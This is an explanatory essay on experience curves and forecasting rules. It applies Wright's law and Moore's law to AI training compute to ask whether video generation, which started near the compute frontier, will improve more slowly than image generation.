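# Do new AI capabilities that start at large scale improve more slowly? Evidence from experience curves

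## What is an experience curve, and what does it mean for an AI capability to start at large scale?

An experience curve describes how a technology gets cheaper as people make more of it. An aircraft engineer published the best-known early example in 1936, and forecasters have since fitted such curves to solar panels, transistors, chemicals and beer. Applying the idea to artificial intelligence, with computing power in place of production, raises a puzzle about generated images and video.

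Image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, went from crude to convincing in a few years. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults could identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 the figure is 54%, and guessing would get about 50%. Developers of video generators were already using far more computing power than this kind of image generator needed by the time their models produced striking results. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, training Meta's Movie Gen took slightly under 10^25 arithmetic operations, while training Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator well past the crude stage, took fewer than 10^23.

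If rapid growth in computing power drove much of the progress in images, and video has less room left for such growth, then video should improve more slowly. This hypothesis can easily be too vague to test, mostly because it can leave unclear what counts as experience and whether "slower" means less improvement per year or per doubling of experience.

### Wright's law

Theodore Paul Wright was director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), a US Air Force thesis surveying the early literature, dates his interest in how cost varies with quantity to 1922. In his 1936 article, Wright proposed that the average labour per aircraft falls by a constant fraction each time the total number built doubles. If the first 10 aircraft took 100 hours each on average and the fraction is 20%,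 the first 20 average 80 hours and the first 40 average 64. J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, later applied the same rule to the labour in each successive aircraft instead of the running average. Most modern work also tracks the cost of the current unit.

The original evidence was thin. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, notes that one of Wright's data series stopped short of the 150th aircraft and the other short of the 40th. But the pattern held up in shipbuilding, machine tools, speciality chemicals and semiconductors, and it has a simple formula:

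C = C₀ (X / X₀)^(−b)

Here X is cumulative production, the total made so far, and C is the cost of a unit at that point. C₀ and X₀ are the cost and cumulative production when the record starts. The exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. When X doubles, cost falls to 2^(−b) of its previous level, so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so the learning rate is about 20%. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, would reduce cost to about 11% of its starting level.

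Solar panels come close to this worked case. Their price fell by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. Boeing's B-17 bomber had a steeper curve, with labour falling by 27.9% per doubling (b = 0.472) in Mishina's simplest fit. Each airframe took about 143,000 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and about 15,000 by August 1944.

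Wright's formula is a straight line when plotted with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and most people mean this line when they say "experience curve". *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses the terms more strictly. It uses "experience curve" for the plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law like the one above.

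### The rival rule: progress by the calendar

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use a generalised version that applies to the cost of any technology:

C = C₀ e^(−mt)

In this formula, t is time in years and m is a constant. With m = 0.22, cost falls by about 20% a year. The formula does not include production, so under the generalised Moore's law cost falls at the same rate whether a factory stands idle or triples its output.

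These two accounts of progress are hard to tell apart in most historical data. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that X = X₀ e^(gt), Wright's formula becomes C = C₀ e^(−bgt), which is the generalised Moore's law with m = bg. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues then checked 62 technologies and found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the exponent they measured directly was close to m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) states that the two laws are observationally equivalent when experience grows at a constant rate. This equivalence does not show how accurately either law forecasts. Their predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes, and a capability that starts large may be such a case.

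### Training compute, the frontier and effective compute

For AI, the usual candidate to replace X is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a decimal point. The totals are so large that people discuss them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

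The frontier is the largest training run at a given date, in any modality (text, images, video, speech or another kind of data). Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts it as the running maximum of estimated training compute, which was still growing exponentially in August 2026. Because the frontier moves, whether a run counts as large depends on its date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead uses a fixed threshold, counting any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as large-scale, which is convenient for regulators but less useful here. The hypothesis concerns starting scale, the compute of a capability's first widely noticed systems relative to the largest runs of the time. A modality that starts a thousandfold below the frontier can grow a thousandfold relative to the frontier before catching up, while one that starts fivefold below can grow only fivefold.

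Raw compute also leaves out algorithmic progress, in which newer methods reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute includes both by multiplying training compute by the gains from better methods. If a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on a run whose methods need only a quarter of last year's compute for the same result, the run's effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP by last year's standard. Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses effective compute as the key input to AI progress, but acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses differences between small and large scales. If a new method helps small runs more than large ones, a single multiplier would overstate the gains for capabilities that began at large scale, such as video.

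### When developers do not disclose their compute

Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used for training, so most comparisons rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, includes a worked example for ImageGPT, an early OpenAI image generator. OpenAI disclosed that it used roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100 processors. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second in the number format Epoch assumes, but large training runs rarely get near that peak, so Epoch uses 30% of it. Multiplying that rate by 2,500 chip-days and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

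When a model's design is public, Epoch prefers to count the operations. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Running one piece of data through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. A model with a billion parameters trained once on a trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

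When Epoch AI knows neither a model's hardware nor its design, it estimates the model's compute from its performance. It fits a curve to models with known compute and test scores, then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. When Epoch tried this on language models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Image and video models have no common tests to fit. Epoch placed OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 above 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that people preferred their clips to those of Meta's Movie Gen and that both companies had more hardware than Meta's result implied they needed. It labels those entries speculative, which in its database means an uncertainty of about 31 times in either direction.

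Compute estimates inferred from a system's quality cannot be used to test whether compute produces quality. Epoch advises leaving benchmark-derived estimates out of such analyses, and the same objection applies to estimates that rely on user preference. For video, this rules out some of the best-known systems.

### What stands for production, and what stands for cost?

Even with perfect data, fitting an experience curve to AI requires choosing a measure of experience. The compute of the largest run so far is the easiest to find, and most charts of AI progress show it. But it arguably measures scale more than experience, much like the size of a factory rather than the number of aircraft it has built. Cumulative compute, the sum over all runs, is closer to the quantity in Wright's formula. The two measures rise together while runs grow steadily. For example, runs of 1, 10 and 100 units bring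 the cumulative total to 1, 11 and 111. If growth then stalls, three more runs of 100 leave the largest run unchanged but raise the total to 411, nearly two further doublings. Aircraft data have the same problem. Mishina observes that cumulative output and the rate of output usually rise together, so statistics alone can seldom separate learning from economies of scale.

The number of outputs, such as images or clips generated, is the closest match to Wright's variable. By this measure, video generation started at small scale, like everything else, however much compute went into its first good models. The objection to this measure is that a trained model does not get better by producing clips the way a workforce gets better by building bombers. Outputs lead to better models only to the extent that developers use them to study failures, collect users' ratings or earn money for the next training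 run.

The engineers who built the first video generators already knew a great deal from working on images and text, so it is unclear how much experience to credit them with at the start. Aircraft makers had the same problem, and the Stanford Research Institute proposed the Stanford-B curve, which Colasuonno describes, to solve it. The curve replaces X with X + B, where B is the number of units' worth of experience that a producer carries over from similar products. With b = 0.32 and no carry-over, the second unit costs 20% less than the first. With B = 10 it costs under 3% less, because going from 11 units of experience to 12 is far less than a doubling. The curve fits the idea of a large start, but B proved so difficult to evaluate that, by one account Colasuonno cites, the institute stopped using its own function. There is no agreed way to set B for video models either.

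Cost is no easier to measure. The price of an output, such as dollars per second of video, is the closest match to Wright's unit cost, but a second of video today is a different product from a second of video two years ago. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with transistors and accepted it in order to have a large dataset. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed quality avoids this problem, and halving that compute has a definite meaning, as halving a cost does. But this measure requires an agreed standard of quality, which video lacks.

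The remaining kind of evidence is human preference, where people compare two outputs and pick one, or try to tell a generated image from a photograph. This evidence is the closest to what users care about, but the hardest to put on an experience curve. Once people are guessing, at a detection rate of about 50%, the rate can't show further progress. Ratings built from paired comparisons, such as the Elo system from chess, don't have this limit, but they are only relative. Their zero point is arbitrary, so a 20% rise in an Elo rating isn't meaningful in the way a 20% fall in price is. An analyst can instead compare the points gained per doubling of compute, since a given gap in points always corresponds to the same odds of winning.

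The choice of output measure can greatly change the answer. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compared several measures of the field's output. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the long run, while an index they built from machine-learning benchmarks, covering a shorter and more recent period, doubled every two and a half to three years. Using one kind of measure for images and another for video could therefore make a slowdown appear or disappear without any change in the technology.

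### Per doubling or per year

Wright's formula contains only the ratio X / X₀, so a doubling brings the same benefit to a capability that starts at 10^25 FLOP as to one that starts at 10^21, provided b is the same. Under Wright's law, a large start can therefore affect the speed of improvement only by changing how quickly the next doublings arrive.

At a fixed learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 36% a year if experience doubles every six months, by 20% if it doubles every year, and by about 11% if it doubles every two years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that experience with image generation doubled every six months while it was catching up with the frontier, and that experience with video, which starts near the frontier, doubles every year. Video would then improve at a little over half the yearly pace, even though each doubling would still cut cost by 20%.

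Under the generalised Moore's law there would be no such slowdown, because improvement would depend on time rather than experience. If video gained less than images from each doubling of experience, b would be lower for video, perhaps because moving pictures are harder, but this would not be evidence about the effect of starting scale. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know how fast both quality and experience grew over the same period for images and for video. A chart of quality against date doesn't show how fast experience grew.

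## Why might a large start slow later progress?

The claim that video will improve more slowly than images because it started large could mean any of three things:

- Doublings arrive more slowly, because a capability that inherits a large stock of experience takes longer to double it.
- Catch-up ends sooner, because a capability that starts near the frontier soon runs out of room to outgrow it.
- Each doubling brings a smaller gain, because the experience curve flattens at large scale.

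Slower doublings and a shorter catch-up both follow from Wright's law. A smaller gain per doubling needs a further assumption, because the gain is constant under Wright's law.

### Sahal's identity

Sahal's route from Wright's law to the generalised Moore's law also works in reverse, without assuming that production causes anything. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, X = X₀e^(gt), and cost falls exponentially, C = C₀e^(−mt). Solving the production equation for time gives t = ln(X / X₀) / g. Substituting this into the cost equation gives

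C = C₀ (X / X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's formula with b = m/g. Any two steady exponentials produce an experience curve when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other.

The measured exponent can therefore be misleading when g changes. Suppose the generalised Moore's law is true and cost falls by 20% a year regardless of production. While experience doubles every year, the measured b is 0.32. If experience then doubles only every two years, the measured b rises to 0.64, a learning rate of 36%. So if progress depends on time rather than production, a capability whose experience grows slowly should have an unusually steep experience curve.

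Milk is an extreme case because experience with producing it grew by only about 0.7% a year in the data of Lafond and colleagues, or one doubling per century. Their cost measure, which for milk is a measure of performance, improved by about 2% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an exponent of about 2.6 and a learning rate of 83% per doubling. The learning rate for transistors, whose experience doubled every 14 months, was about 45%. Milk's higher rate presumably doesn't mean that dairy farmers learned better than chip engineers. Comparing learning rates for images and video could mislead in the same way if experience grew at very different speeds.

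### Inherited experience

The slow-doubling version of the hypothesis is about the stock of experience at the start. Call that stock E₀, and let q₀ be the yearly rate of output at the start, growing at rate g. Output after t years is q₀e^(gt), and adding up everything so far gives

E(t) = E₀ + (q₀ / g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Experience grows at the rate q₀e^(gt) / E(t). At the start this rate is q₀ / E₀, which is small if the initial stock of experience is large compared with output. Much later, cumulative new output far exceeds the initial stock, and the rate approaches g.

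In between, experience grows at rate g from the beginning if the initial stock is E₀ = q₀ / g. This is how much a producer would have accumulated if output had always grown at rate g. Lafond and colleagues use a yearly version of this formula to estimate the missing early history of their technologies. They note that for products whose output grows slowly, such as milk, the estimated stock is large, which lowers the growth rate of experience and raises the exponent. In this sense, a capability starts large when its inherited experience exceeds q₀ / g.

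For example, suppose output starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year (g = 0.69), and the producer inherits 10 units of experience. Experience initially grows at 10% a year, so with b = 0.32, cost initially falls at about 3% a year. If the producer had inherited only 1.4 units (q₀ / g), cost would fall by 20% a year from the beginning. The slowdown fades fairly quickly, and after about 2.6 years, experience with the larger inheritance is growing at half its eventual rate.

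The Stanford-B curve, which adds B units of inherited experience to the producer's own output x, expresses the same idea without time in it:

C = C₁ (x + B)^(−b)

Here C₁ is what the first unit would cost a producer with no prior experience. Harris (2017), in *Learning Curves: An Alternative Analysis*, a US Air Force thesis that compares such formulas, describes B as a sideways shift of the ordinary curve. If an analyst plots cost against x alone on log scales, the slope is b multiplied by x / (x + B). It starts close to zero, reaches half of b when the producer's own output equals B, and approaches b only once x is much larger than B. An analyst who ignores the inherited experience will therefore see a learning rate that starts low and rises.

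On this curve, a producer with inherited experience improves more slowly at first but starts with lower costs. With B = 10 and b = 0.32, its first unit costs 46% of what a beginner's first unit costs, and the beginner reaches that cost only at its 11th unit. The experienced producer's costs are never higher than the beginner's at the same level of output. Inherited experience could therefore make video improve more slowly and still be a great advantage, because video skipped the early part of the curve, where costs are highest.

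### A worked example of catch-up

The shorter-catch-up explanation is easier to quantify because it depends on the size of training runs, whereas nobody knows how to measure inheritance. Training runs in a modality far below the frontier can grow quickly on existing hardware. Epoch AI suggests this as a plausible explanation for AI in general before 2018, when experiments were small relative to the available compute. In this account, growth slowed beyond about 10^22 FLOP because developers needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

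It estimates that training compute for notable language models grew by 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Among the ten largest, compute grew by about 5x a year after mid-2020, once they had caught up with the frontier. The 9.5x figure is only a rough measure of catch-up growth because it covers the whole period and a wider set of models.

If a modality's compute grows 9.5x a year and the frontier's grows 5x, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1.9 each year. A modality that starts 100x below the frontier needs ln(100) / ln(1.9), or about 7.2 years, to catch up, while one that starts 4x below needs about 2.2 years. Over four years, the first grows at the fast rate throughout, so its compute rises by 9.5⁴, or about 8,100x. The second catches up and then grows only as fast as the frontier, so its compute rises by 4 × 5⁴, or 2,500x. With b = 0.32, cost falls about 18-fold for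 the modality that started smaller and about 12-fold for the one that started larger.

Once the large starter has caught up, its cost falls by about 40% a year, against 51% for the modality still catching up. This difference is smaller than might be expected from the threefold gap in compute, because under a power law with a low exponent, a large difference in experience produces only a small difference in cost. For the first 2.2 years, the two costs fall equally fast because both modalities are growing at the same rate. A test limited to the first two years of video generation would therefore find no difference even if the hypothesis were true.

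The result depends heavily on how fast the frontier grows. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the 5x figure is 3.1x to 7.3x. The table holds catch-up growth at 9.5x a year, b at 0.32 and the period at four years. It also includes a case where the frontier grows by only 1.4x a year, roughly the rate at which hardware gets cheaper.

| Frontier growth per year | Compute growth, starting 100x below | Compute growth, starting 4x below | Fall in cost, starting 100x below | Fall in cost, starting 4x below |
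|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3x | 8,100x | 8,100x | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| 5x | 8,100x | 2,500x | 18-fold | 12-fold |
| 3.1x | 8,100x | 370x | 18-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 1.4x | 380x | 15x | 6.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

At the top of Epoch's range, a large start makes no difference to compute growth within four years, because even the modality that started 4x below the frontier is still catching up. At the bottom, the difference is almost threefold. The catch-up rate also matters. If a modality can grow only 6x a year while the frontier grows 5x, closing even a 4x gap takes more than seven years, so compute grows about 1,300x in four years from either starting point.

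Under Wright's law, a large start can slow progress for several years, but not indefinitely. Once both modalities have caught up with the frontier, they improve at its pace. Each one's compute has then grown in total by its original gap multiplied by the frontier's growth. The ratio between their total growth therefore stays fixed at 100 / 4, or 25, and the ratio between their falls in cost stays at 25^0.32, or about 2.8.

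### Why learning curves are power laws

All of this assumes that a constant exponent describes AI. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) offers a reason why it might. In the model, a learner meets situations one after another and masters each one the first time it comes up. The learning level is the probability that the learner has already mastered the next situation.

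If all K situations are equally common, the unmastered share after D examples is about e^(−D/K), an exponential. In most real tasks, though, a few situations are very common and many others are rare. If the k-th most common situation occurs with probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), where a smaller β means a heavier tail of rare cases, the unmastered share falls as D^(−β/(1+β)), a power law. With β = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so each doubling of examples removes about 21% of what remains, close to the classic learning rate for aircraft.

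Intuitively, after D examples a learner has met most situations that occur more often than once in D examples, and has missed most of the rest. Doubling the examples adds situations up to about twice as rare. Video models presumably see many clips of people walking and very few of a glass bouncing off a carpet. A model trained on a huge dataset has already mastered the common cases and has to learn the rare ones, so each extra clip improves it only a little. Novikov's account therefore explains why a capability that starts at large scale needs so much more experience for each further step, but it gives no reason to expect the exponent to fall, because the proportional gain per doubling remains the same.

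The exponent for compute is lower than for data because developers have to split extra compute between a larger model and more examples. Novikov cites estimates for language models in which the error that training can remove falls with an exponent of about 0.34 in model size and about 0.34 in the number of examples. The best split then gives an exponent of about 0.17 in compute. If this error replaced cost in the worked example, the small starter would improve about 4.6-fold in four years and the large one 3.8-fold, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data.

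The model treats each situation as either mastered or not, with no transfer between them, and Novikov acknowledges that it leaves out generalisation. This is a serious gap here, because the engineers who built video generators were relying on transfer from images to video. The fit of a power law is also weak evidence for the rare-situations explanation. Novikov shows that differences between learners, and differences in how fast the parts of a model's error shrink during training, produce curves that are hard to distinguish in data.

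### When would each doubling bring less?

A large start can reduce the gain per doubling only if the curve flattens as experience accumulates. The simplest cause would be a floor on costs. De Jong's formula, which Harris also tests, adds a constant cost for the part of the work that machines do, which practice does not reduce. Suppose a product costs 100 at first, of which 20 can never fall, and the rest follows a 20% learning rate. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 16%, but the eleventh cuts it by only 6%. Two producers on the same curve would therefore report very different learning rates if one began measuring ten doublings later.

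Manufacturing data give this some support. *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs* (Elshaw and colleagues, 2021) tested a formula, proposed by the cost analyst Boone in 2018, in which the exponent shrinks as output grows. The formula fitted production data for 169 US military items better than the traditional curves did. But the paper concluded that diminishing learning rates were "present but not pervasive", and few of the variables suggested by theory could explain where they appeared.

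The better fit is weaker evidence for Boone's formula than it seems, because the formula has one more adjustable constant than Wright's and turns into Wright's when that constant is very large. It should therefore fit the same data at least as well. A harder test is to fit the formula to early units and forecast the cost of later ones, which Boone's original study did not do. The formula also predicts that costs eventually rise back towards that of the first unit, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute. The claim that each doubling brings less improvement in video needs separate evidence.

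### What would slow the frontier?

Once a modality's training compute has caught up with the frontier, it can grow only as fast as the frontier does, and that growth may slow. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. It also finds that most of the growth in training compute across AI since 2010 came from higher spending, while better hardware contributed less. Spending can't keep rising this fast indefinitely.

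Nesov (2025) estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing by about 3.55x a year, while computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.4x. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026. On the same trend it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably require a transformative commercial success first. If funding stops rising, growth slows to 1.4x a year. The largest systems' computing power might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that growth at 1.4x a year would take about 22 years.

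A commenter on the post started from chip production instead of budgets and estimated growth of 1.56x a year, a milder slowdown. Nesov replied that cutting chip makers' profit margins would save at most about three of the 22 years. Another commenter guessed that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to make full use of the compute they have.

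Construction time may limit growth in compute before money does. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips for up to $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and investing $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors prefer to scale up in steps and check the returns, so longer waits also delay those checks. On these assumptions, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch adds that training runs could keep growing 5x annually for a year or two after growth in total compute slows, if laboratories give them a larger share.

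Some of this is now out of date. Epoch itself noted that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, updated in November 2026, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Spending has also kept rising. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Epoch interprets OpenAI's internal forecasts to mean that the company's data centre capacity will grow by about 2.5x a year to the end of 2027, down from 3x in 2023–2025.

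The length of training runs has a nearer limit. It has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worth the wait, and frontier training runs would reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

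When the frontier grows more slowly, progress slows first for capabilities that started at large scale. Those still far below the frontier can keep catching up for a while, as the last row of the table illustrates. This makes the hypothesis harder to test. If video progress slows in the late 2020s, either its large start or its later timing could be the cause, because image generators did their catching up while the frontier was still growing quickly.

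### What could offset a large start?

Inherited methods are the most obvious possible explanation. But video developers can keep borrowing new techniques from images and text, so a modality at the frontier can keep improving quickly if its methods do. A late starter like video benefits only as far as methods transfer, and it gains relative to images only if it borrows more techniques than it contributes.

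Some evidence also suggests that progress doesn't need accumulated production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee showing that technologies improved significantly before much production experience had built up. They also cite a study by Magee and colleagues in which costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured in patents, did not grow exponentially. If AI is like these cases, the starting scale would matter much less.

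More money could also keep a large start from slowing later progress. One argument in the experience-curve studies that Lafond and colleagues review is that experience raises expected sales, which justify spending on research. An impressive first system might justify that spending without years of production. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Nesov expects developers to put some of their compute into training on video as unused text runs out around 2028. However, Epoch also finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so video has to compete for chips with products that may earn more. Money that pays for larger training runs everywhere also raises the frontier for every modality.

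The argument that more researchers would speed up progress rests on factory studies. Harris reviews research on wartime aircraft production and reports that most of the gains on the B-17 came from better management and larger scale rather than workers' growing skill. Harris also describes a study by Epple and co-authors of a truck plant that split its one shift into two. The new second shift was as productive as the first, which suggests that the plant had built its experience into its organisation and equipment. The second shift then improved more slowly, which the study attributes to weaker oversight by managers and industrial engineers. The hypothesis predicts a similar pattern for video, with a strong start followed by slower progress, but the shift slowed because it received less engineering attention. If a large early success draws many more researchers to video than image generation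 had at the same stage, their work could outweigh the slower growth in compute.

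## Which forecasting rules predicted best for past technologies?

The worked example of catch-up growth assumed Wright's law. Under the generalised Moore's law, starting at large scale would not slow a modality's improvement, so it matters which rule forecasts better. Wright's law has forecast past technologies slightly better than Moore's, but mostly on records where production grew so smoothly that the two rules' forecasts could hardly differ.

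### How a hindcast works

A hindcast tests how well a rule forecasts data it was not fitted to. An analyst picks a past year, fits the rule only to data from before that year, forecasts the years that followed, and compares the forecasts with what happened. The analyst then moves forward a year and repeats the process. If each fit uses six years of data, a 20-year record gives 105 forecasts at horizons from one to 14 years. The forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests.

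Nagy and colleagues made the largest early comparison of rules by this method, covering 62 technologies that include chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used only records with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production for the same unit of product, and the longest ran for 39 years. They measured each error as the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast. On this scale, forecasts of $200 and $50 for a product that costs $100 have errors of the same size, and errors for transistors and aluminium can be compared despite their different prices.

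### Six rules on 62 technologies

The study compared six rules. Each sets the logarithm of cost equal to a constant plus the terms in the table, where t is the year, X is cumulative production, q is production in the current year, and p and r are constants fitted to the data.

| Rule | Terms | What drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Moore | p·t | The calendar |
| Wright | p·log X | Experience |
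| Lagged Wright | p·log(X − q) | Experience up to the previous year |
| Goddard | p·log q | The current scale of production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | p·log q + r·log(X − q) | Scale and past experience |
| Nordhaus | p·t + r·log X | The calendar and experience |

Goddard argued in 1982 that economies of scale explain all of the progress that others credit to learning. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large maker of speciality chemicals. William Nordhaus published the combined rule in a 2009 paper on the perils of learning models. For AI, Goddard's rule corresponds roughly to tracking the largest training run, and Wright's to the total compute of all runs so far.

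Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's rule did significantly worse than the others at short horizons. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen rule did worse at long horizons, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra constant. Moore's law also did somewhat worse than Wright's at long horizons, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Goddard's rule, which uses annual production, predicted poorly at short horizons. This suggests that cumulative production improves forecasts and that learning lowers costs beyond what economies of scale explain. But Goddard's rule was only slightly worse, so scale probably matters too. The data could not separate the two effects well, because annual production rarely fell by much in any of the 62 records. A technology whose output collapsed would be a better test, since Goddard's rule implies that its cost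 should rise again.

Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus rule from the comparison because it fitted the past well and then made large, erratic errors. For example, suppose experience doubles every year and cost falls by 20% a year. Under the rule, the fall could be due entirely to the passage of time, entirely to experience, or to a very strong learning effect that halves cost at each doubling, partly offset by a time effect that raises cost by 60% a year. All three explanations fit the record perfectly, so small random variations in the data determine which one the analyst gets. If experience then starts doubling only every two years, the three explanations lead to forecasts that cost will fall by 20% a year, fall by about 10% a year, and rise by about 13% a year, respectively.

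### Why the technology mattered more than the rule

Errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon under every rule. The square root of the log error started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. This means a typical forecast was off by about 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years, and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

Forecast errors depended much more on the technology than on the rule. A rule that combined the lowest starting error and the slowest error growth among the five would be off by a factor of about 1.4 after ten years, compared with about 1.7 for a rule that combined the highest and the fastest. At the extremes of the fitted range, forecasts would be off by about 5% after ten years for an easy technology and by a factor of 3.5 for a hard one. Nagy and colleagues put the spread between technologies at about ten times the spread between rules. Beer,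 sodium, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Some technologies' costs fluctuate more than others, and a sudden price rise makes every rule's forecast less accurate. Farmer and Lafond (2015) found in *How predictable is technological progress?* that when costs fall faster, they also fluctuate more. They define volatility as the standard deviation of the yearly change in log cost. Across 53 technologies, it was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, while the price of DRAM memory chips fell by about 36% a year with a volatility of 0.38. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance, but they suggest that investors may trade risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

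If AI follows the same pattern, all of these rules will forecast its progress poorly. The gap between forecasts for images and video will reflect how erratic progress is in each, as well as where each started.

### Why smooth production hides the difference

As Sahal argued, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts when experience grows at a constant rate. In practice it usually does, partly because cumulative production is a sum, which smooths out yearly ups and downs. Lafond and colleagues derived the size of this effect. If production grows by about 10% a year on average, and that growth typically varies by 10 percentage points from year to year, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about two points.

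Lafond and colleagues then ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, fitting the model to six years of data at a time and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. They related the change in cost to the change in experience, so each forecast started from the latest known cost. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a trend line through the whole record, and the latest cost could be well above or below that line. Lafond and colleagues also calculated how large each forecast's error should be if Wright's law were true, and checked the real errors against many simulated datasets with the same number of technologies and years. The real errors were compatible with the model, so forecasters can use it to give a realistic range, whereas most users of experience curves give a single number.

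In this test Wright's law again predicted slightly better than Moore's, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two rules usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. For solar panels their central forecasts were almost identical, with log cost falling by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and by 0.1213 under Moore's.

Even this small lead overstates how useful Wright's law would have been at the time, because the test used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Those figures also contain some information about the prices being predicted, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

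An earlier study by Alberth found that Wright's law predicted far better than a time trend, but Alberth scored forecasts a given number of doublings ahead instead of a given number of years. This may explain some of the disagreement, although Alberth's data and statistical model also differed.

Nagy and colleagues use solar power to show how a change in the growth rate of production would distinguish Wright's law from Moore's. Cumulative solar production was doubling about every three years. If that growth suddenly sped up, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Their database did not contain enough cases of this kind to determine which law predicts better.

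A modality that catches up with the frontier is such a case, with growth slowing down instead of speeding up. In the earlier example, cost falls 51% a year before catch-up. After catch-up, it falls 40% a year under Wright's law but still 51% under Moore's. Four years after catch-up, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 2.3.

### How large should a forecast error be?

Whether anyone could detect a factor of 2.3 depends on how far forecasts normally stray. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. Their forecast takes the latest cost and extends it at the average rate of the past few years. If s is the volatility, t the number of years ahead, and n the number of yearly changes in the record, the expected squared error is roughly

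s² (t + t²/n)

The t term comes from shocks between now and the forecast date, which past data cannot predict. The t²/n term comes from misjudging the average rate of change. That error repeats every year, so its effect grows with the square of the horizon, but the error shrinks with more data.

If the volatility is s, a forecast four years ahead based on three years of changes has a squared error of s² × (4 + 16/3), or about 9.3s². With twenty years of changes, the squared error is s² × (4 + 16/20), or 4.8s². The typical error therefore falls only from about 3.1s to 2.2s. For solar panels, whose volatility is about 0.15, the forecast would typically be off by a factor of 1.6 with three years of changes and 1.4 with twenty.

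Both figures assume that the forecaster knows s. Usually the forecaster has to estimate it from the same short record, and an estimate that is too low makes the errors look larger than expected. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying by (n − 1)/(n − 3). This adds about 12% to the expected squared error, relative to the estimated volatility, when n is 20, and doubles it when n is 5. With three changes, the formula divides by zero. Someone with three or four years of data on video generators would have to use a value of s estimated from other technologies.

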